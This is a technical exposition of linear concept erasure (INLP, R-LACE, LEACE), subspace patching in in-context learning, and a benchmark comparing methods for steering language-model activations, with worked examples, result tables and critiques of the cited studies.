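Deleting the direction of the reading weights removes the best readout but leaves most of the difference between the class means. INLP would first delete (1, 2). A classifier trained on what remains would still work, so INLP would then delete the only remaining dimension.

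### Erasure as a game

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, look for the projection that makes a property as hard as possible for any linear predictor to recover. They fix the number of directions to remove, k, and set up a game between a predictor with weights θ and a projection Π onto k directions:

min over θ, max over Π:  Σ loss(yᵢ, θᵀ(I − Π)xᵢ)

The predictor's weights are chosen to minimize the loss, and the projection is chosen to maximize it. The recommended number of directions to remove, k, is the smallest that maximizes the loss, because removing more damages the activations without raising the loss further.

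For least-squares regression on one centred target, the game has an exact solution with k = 1, which is to remove the direction Xᵀy, the covariance between the activations and the target. The predictor's error then equals the variance of y, the same as without access to the activations. INLP removes the direction of the regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which is generally different, so it can remove more directions than necessary. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP finds the best subspace for the partial least squares objective, which involves only the covariance.

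There is no such formula for classification, and the set of projections onto exactly k directions is not convex. R-LACE replaces this set with its convex hull, the Fantope, which contains every symmetric matrix Π whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k. (The paper gives the same sum for I − Π, the matrix that is kept, but its eigenvalues should add up to d − k.) The algorithm alternates between a gradient step for the predictor and one for the projection, and moves the matrix back into the Fantope after each round. A fractional eigenvalue only shrinks the component along its direction instead of removing it, so the final matrix has to be rounded to a true projection.

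The relaxation resembles replacing a rank cap with the nuclear norm, except that here the rank applies to what is removed. Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to remove binary gender from GloVe word vectors and BERT activations, and report that it also reduced bias in nonlinear classifiers. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes INLP and R-LACE as two methods that aim for linear guardedness, where no linear predictor can use the activations to do better than a constant guess.

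### The condition for defeating every linear probe

A linear probe trained with cross-entropy, or any other convex loss, does no better than a constant prediction exactly when every class has the same mean activation. By Jensen's inequality, a probe's average loss on the examples of a class is at least its loss at that class's mean. If the class means are equal, the probe gives the same scores at all of them, so predicting those scores for every example does at least as well as the probe. If the mean μₖ of some class k differs from the overall mean μ, the cross-entropy gradient at W = 0 has a nonzero row nₖ(μ − μₖ), so a small step against the gradient reduces the loss.

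To defeat every linear probe, an edit therefore has to remove the differences μₖ − μ between the class means and the overall mean. These differences sum to zero when weighted by class frequency, so for K classes they span at most K − 1 directions. One direction is enough for two classes, while 45 part-of-speech tags may require as many as 44. Even if a probe reads the tags well from ten directions, deleting only those ten would generally leave differences for a new probe to find.

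Projecting out the span of the mean differences satisfies the condition, but it may change the activations more than necessary. *C²U in RAG* (2026) credits Belrose and colleagues (2023) with a closed-form alternative called LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. Among all edits that equalise the class means by a linear map plus a constant, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change:

x′ = x − S^(1/2) Q S^(−1/2)(x − μ)

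Here S is the covariance of the activations and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the whitened differences S^(−1/2)(μₖ − μ). LEACE whitens the activations, removes their component in that span, and undoes the whitening.

With two classes, this amounts to computing the least-squares readout and subtracting it along the difference between the class means. In the example above, LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (−2x₂, x₂), whereas ordinary projection gives (0, x₂). The best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂ is −2x₂, so LEACE keeps the part of x₁ that x₂ linearly predicts. Its mean squared change is 2.67, compared with 3.27 for ordinary projection. After either edit, a new linear probe performs at chance.

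The same distinction applies to low-rank probes. For a least-squares probe on one-hot labels with no effective rank cap, the activation patterns SBᵀ span exactly the class-mean differences. Erasing the property therefore means removing the patterns, whereas removing the rows of B disables a particular probe.

A linear rule can still classify well when the class means are equal. Suppose one class has x = 1 for 90% of its examples and x = −9 for the rest, and the other class has the same values with opposite signs. Both means are zero, so training with cross-entropy gives a weight of zero, but the sign of x still identifies the class 90% of the time. Nonlinear information also survives. In the earlier example, where the property depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, the class means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and the network's later layers could still compute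 the property.

The guarantee also applies only to the data used to estimate the means. *C²U in RAG* fits both LEACE and INLP on 400 labelled examples per unit. The class means of new examples will differ slightly by chance, so testing erasure requires a new probe and held-out data.

### Patching a subspace during in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (May 2026), Tang, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a small subspace carries the information about the task. They used 34 relations, such as country to capital, with 12 examples per prompt and 90 test questions per relation. They paired each clean prompt with a corrupted one, made for instance by shuffling the answers in the examples.

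At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, they computed the cross-covariance between the activations at the last position and a vector for each correct answer. They kept the leading activation directions, as partial least squares does, until these accounted for 98% of the sum of the squared singular values, which left 73 of 4,096 directions in the main experiment. They describe the result as equivalent to truncating a fitted probe's weights, but the two generally agree only if the activations have equal variance in all directions.

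They then patched activations from clean prompts into runs without a usable set of examples. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, where the same rule chose 45 of 3,584 directions:

| Part of the activation patched | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| Learned subspace | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Everything outside it | 40.0% | 21.0% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% | 57.0% |
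| Clean prompt, for comparison | 66.0% | 57.0% |

The learned subspace restores 78.8% of the lost accuracy in Llama and 83.7% in Qwen. Another test patched in an activation from a prompt about a different relation and measured how often the model's answer followed the new relation. The rate was 58.8% with the learned subspace, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size, 3.3% with a subspace learned from an unrelated task, and 2.5% without any patch.

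These results show that the subspace affects the output, but not that it represents the task. Each target vector is the output-layer row for the first token of a correct answer, and layer 30 is close to the output layer, so the subspace may contain the directions that make particular answers more likely. Patching from a clean run on the same question could then transfer the answer itself instead of the rule for finding it, because the clean run has often already produced the answer. Neither control rules this out, since a random or unrelated subspace would also mostly miss those answer directions. A better test would patch from a different question about the same relation. If the subspace carries the rule, the model should correctly answer the question in its prompt instead of repeating the other question's answer.

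The part of the activation outside the subspace also matters more than one would expect from the 0% recovery in Llama. Tang and colleagues took the change in activation produced by the examples and added it to a run without examples. Adding the part of that change outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy when the change came from one example and 58% when it came from twelve, compared with 51% and about 66% for the part inside.

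They also found that noise inside the subspace did far more damage than noise of the same total size outside it. But the noise inside is spread over 73 directions and the noise outside over 4,023, so the noise inside has about 55 times as much variance per direction on average. Noise in a random 73-dimensional subspace would be a fairer comparison.

In a translation task where the examples determined whether the model should answer in French or Spanish, a 92-dimensional subspace restored only 40.5% of the lost accuracy, compared with 72.0% for the whole activation. However, the subspace switched the output language almost as often as the whole activation did, 65–67% of the time compared with 72%. Choosing the language may therefore need fewer directions than producing the right word.

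### Steering with points from a subspace

Steering changes a model's activations to make it produce a certain kind of output, such as text about animals. Appapogu and colleagues released MAxBench in September 2026 to compare ways of finding a subspace for a concept with many possible values. It covers ten methods, four models and six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. The activations come from the position just before a word such as "lion" or "Egypt" in sentences that GPT-5 wrote.

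Most of the methods describe a concept by k orthogonal unit vectors, the columns of a matrix L, and an offset b, which is the mean activation for the concept. To steer, MAxBench draws a random point from this subspace and moves the model's activation h part of the way towards it:

s = Lz + b, with z drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ² in each direction

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

The spread σ is chosen separately for each method and rank so that as many points as possible have lengths within the range of those of real activations. A grid search sets α, which then decays as the model generates text.

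Each method steers the model on five test instructions, with 30 random points for each. Another language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, rates the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they mention the concept, read fluently and follow the instruction. A fourth score, also from 0 to 2, measures how varied the mentioned examples are. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of all four, so one low score pulls down the total. These are the averages over the six concepts, using each method's best rank for each concept:

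| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between class means | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| Principal component analysis | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Schatten probe | 1.56 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| Plain linear probe | 1.54 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
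| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| One mean-difference direction | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| One trained direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Random points around the mean | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

The tenth method fits a curve through the class means and needs ordered values, so the main comparison uses it only for days of the week. It scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, ahead of prompting at 1.87, but 1.71 in Llama, behind both probes.

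### The plain probe and the Schatten probe

Both probes are softmax classifiers, and both supply the leading activation directions of their trained W for steering. They differ in how they arrive at a rank:

| | Plain probe | Schatten probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training | no low-rank penalty | joint penalty on matching columns of two factors |
| Directions kept | 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 | effective rank of W, rounded |
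| How the rank varies | truncation after training | changing p from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.54 ± 0.13 | 1.56 ± 0.12 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.35 ± 0.33 | 1.38 ± 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.17 ± 0.50 | 1.21 ± 0.45 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.24 ± 0.30 | 1.22 ± 0.32 |

For days of the week, the tested ranks stop at 4. The Schatten probe is ahead in three models and behind in one, by at most 0.04, while the standard deviations are at least 0.12. The MAxBench results therefore don't support preferring the low-rank penalty for steering. They don't measure how well the two probes classify. The sampling also discards much of what the penalty changes, because the random points vary equally along every direction in L, regardless of its singular value.

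Steering with the differences between class means scores slightly higher than steering with either probe in every model. The gaps are small compared with the variation, but they fit the idea that directions useful for reading a class from an activation may not be as useful for changing it. A probe's weights include directions that only cancel noise, and moving an activation along those need not make it resemble a different animal or country. Converting the probe's weights to activation patterns before steering would test this explanation.

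### Offset, rank and prompting

The offset affected the scores more than the directions did. When Appapogu and colleagues set the offset b to zero, scores fell in all four models. In Gemma-3-1B, random points around the concept's mean, with no learned directions, scored 1.39, not far below the 1.54–1.59 of the five leading methods. One likely reason is that activations often share a large average component. A point sampled around zero lacks this component, so moving towards it takes the activation away from the region where the model normally operates.

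In the other three models, random points around the mean scored only 0.31–0.63, so the directions matter there too. The offset also combines the average of all activations with whatever is specific to the concept. Using the mean activation of ordinary text as the offset would separate them.

The offset complicates the paper's conclusion that subspaces steer better than single directions, because all five leading methods have an offset and the two single-direction methods don't. Appapogu and colleagues also moved activations towards a point on the single direction instead of using the common method of adding the direction to the activation, which made the outputs less varied. With an offset, scores were generally stable from rank 1 to rank 16 and rose slightly for some concepts, so much of the apparent advantage of a subspace may come from the offset rather than the extra directions.

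A set of unrelated nouns served as a control. Some real concepts scored lower than this control in Gemma-3-27B, and for some methods in Qwen, so a good score alone does not show that a method has found a concept's structure.

No steering method consistently beat prompting, which means telling the model to talk about the concept and giving it a few examples. Prompting had the highest average in the three larger models. It did badly only in Gemma-3-1B, where it scored 0.67 out of 2 for mentioning the concept, compared with 1.50 for the plain probe and 1.55 for the Schatten probe.
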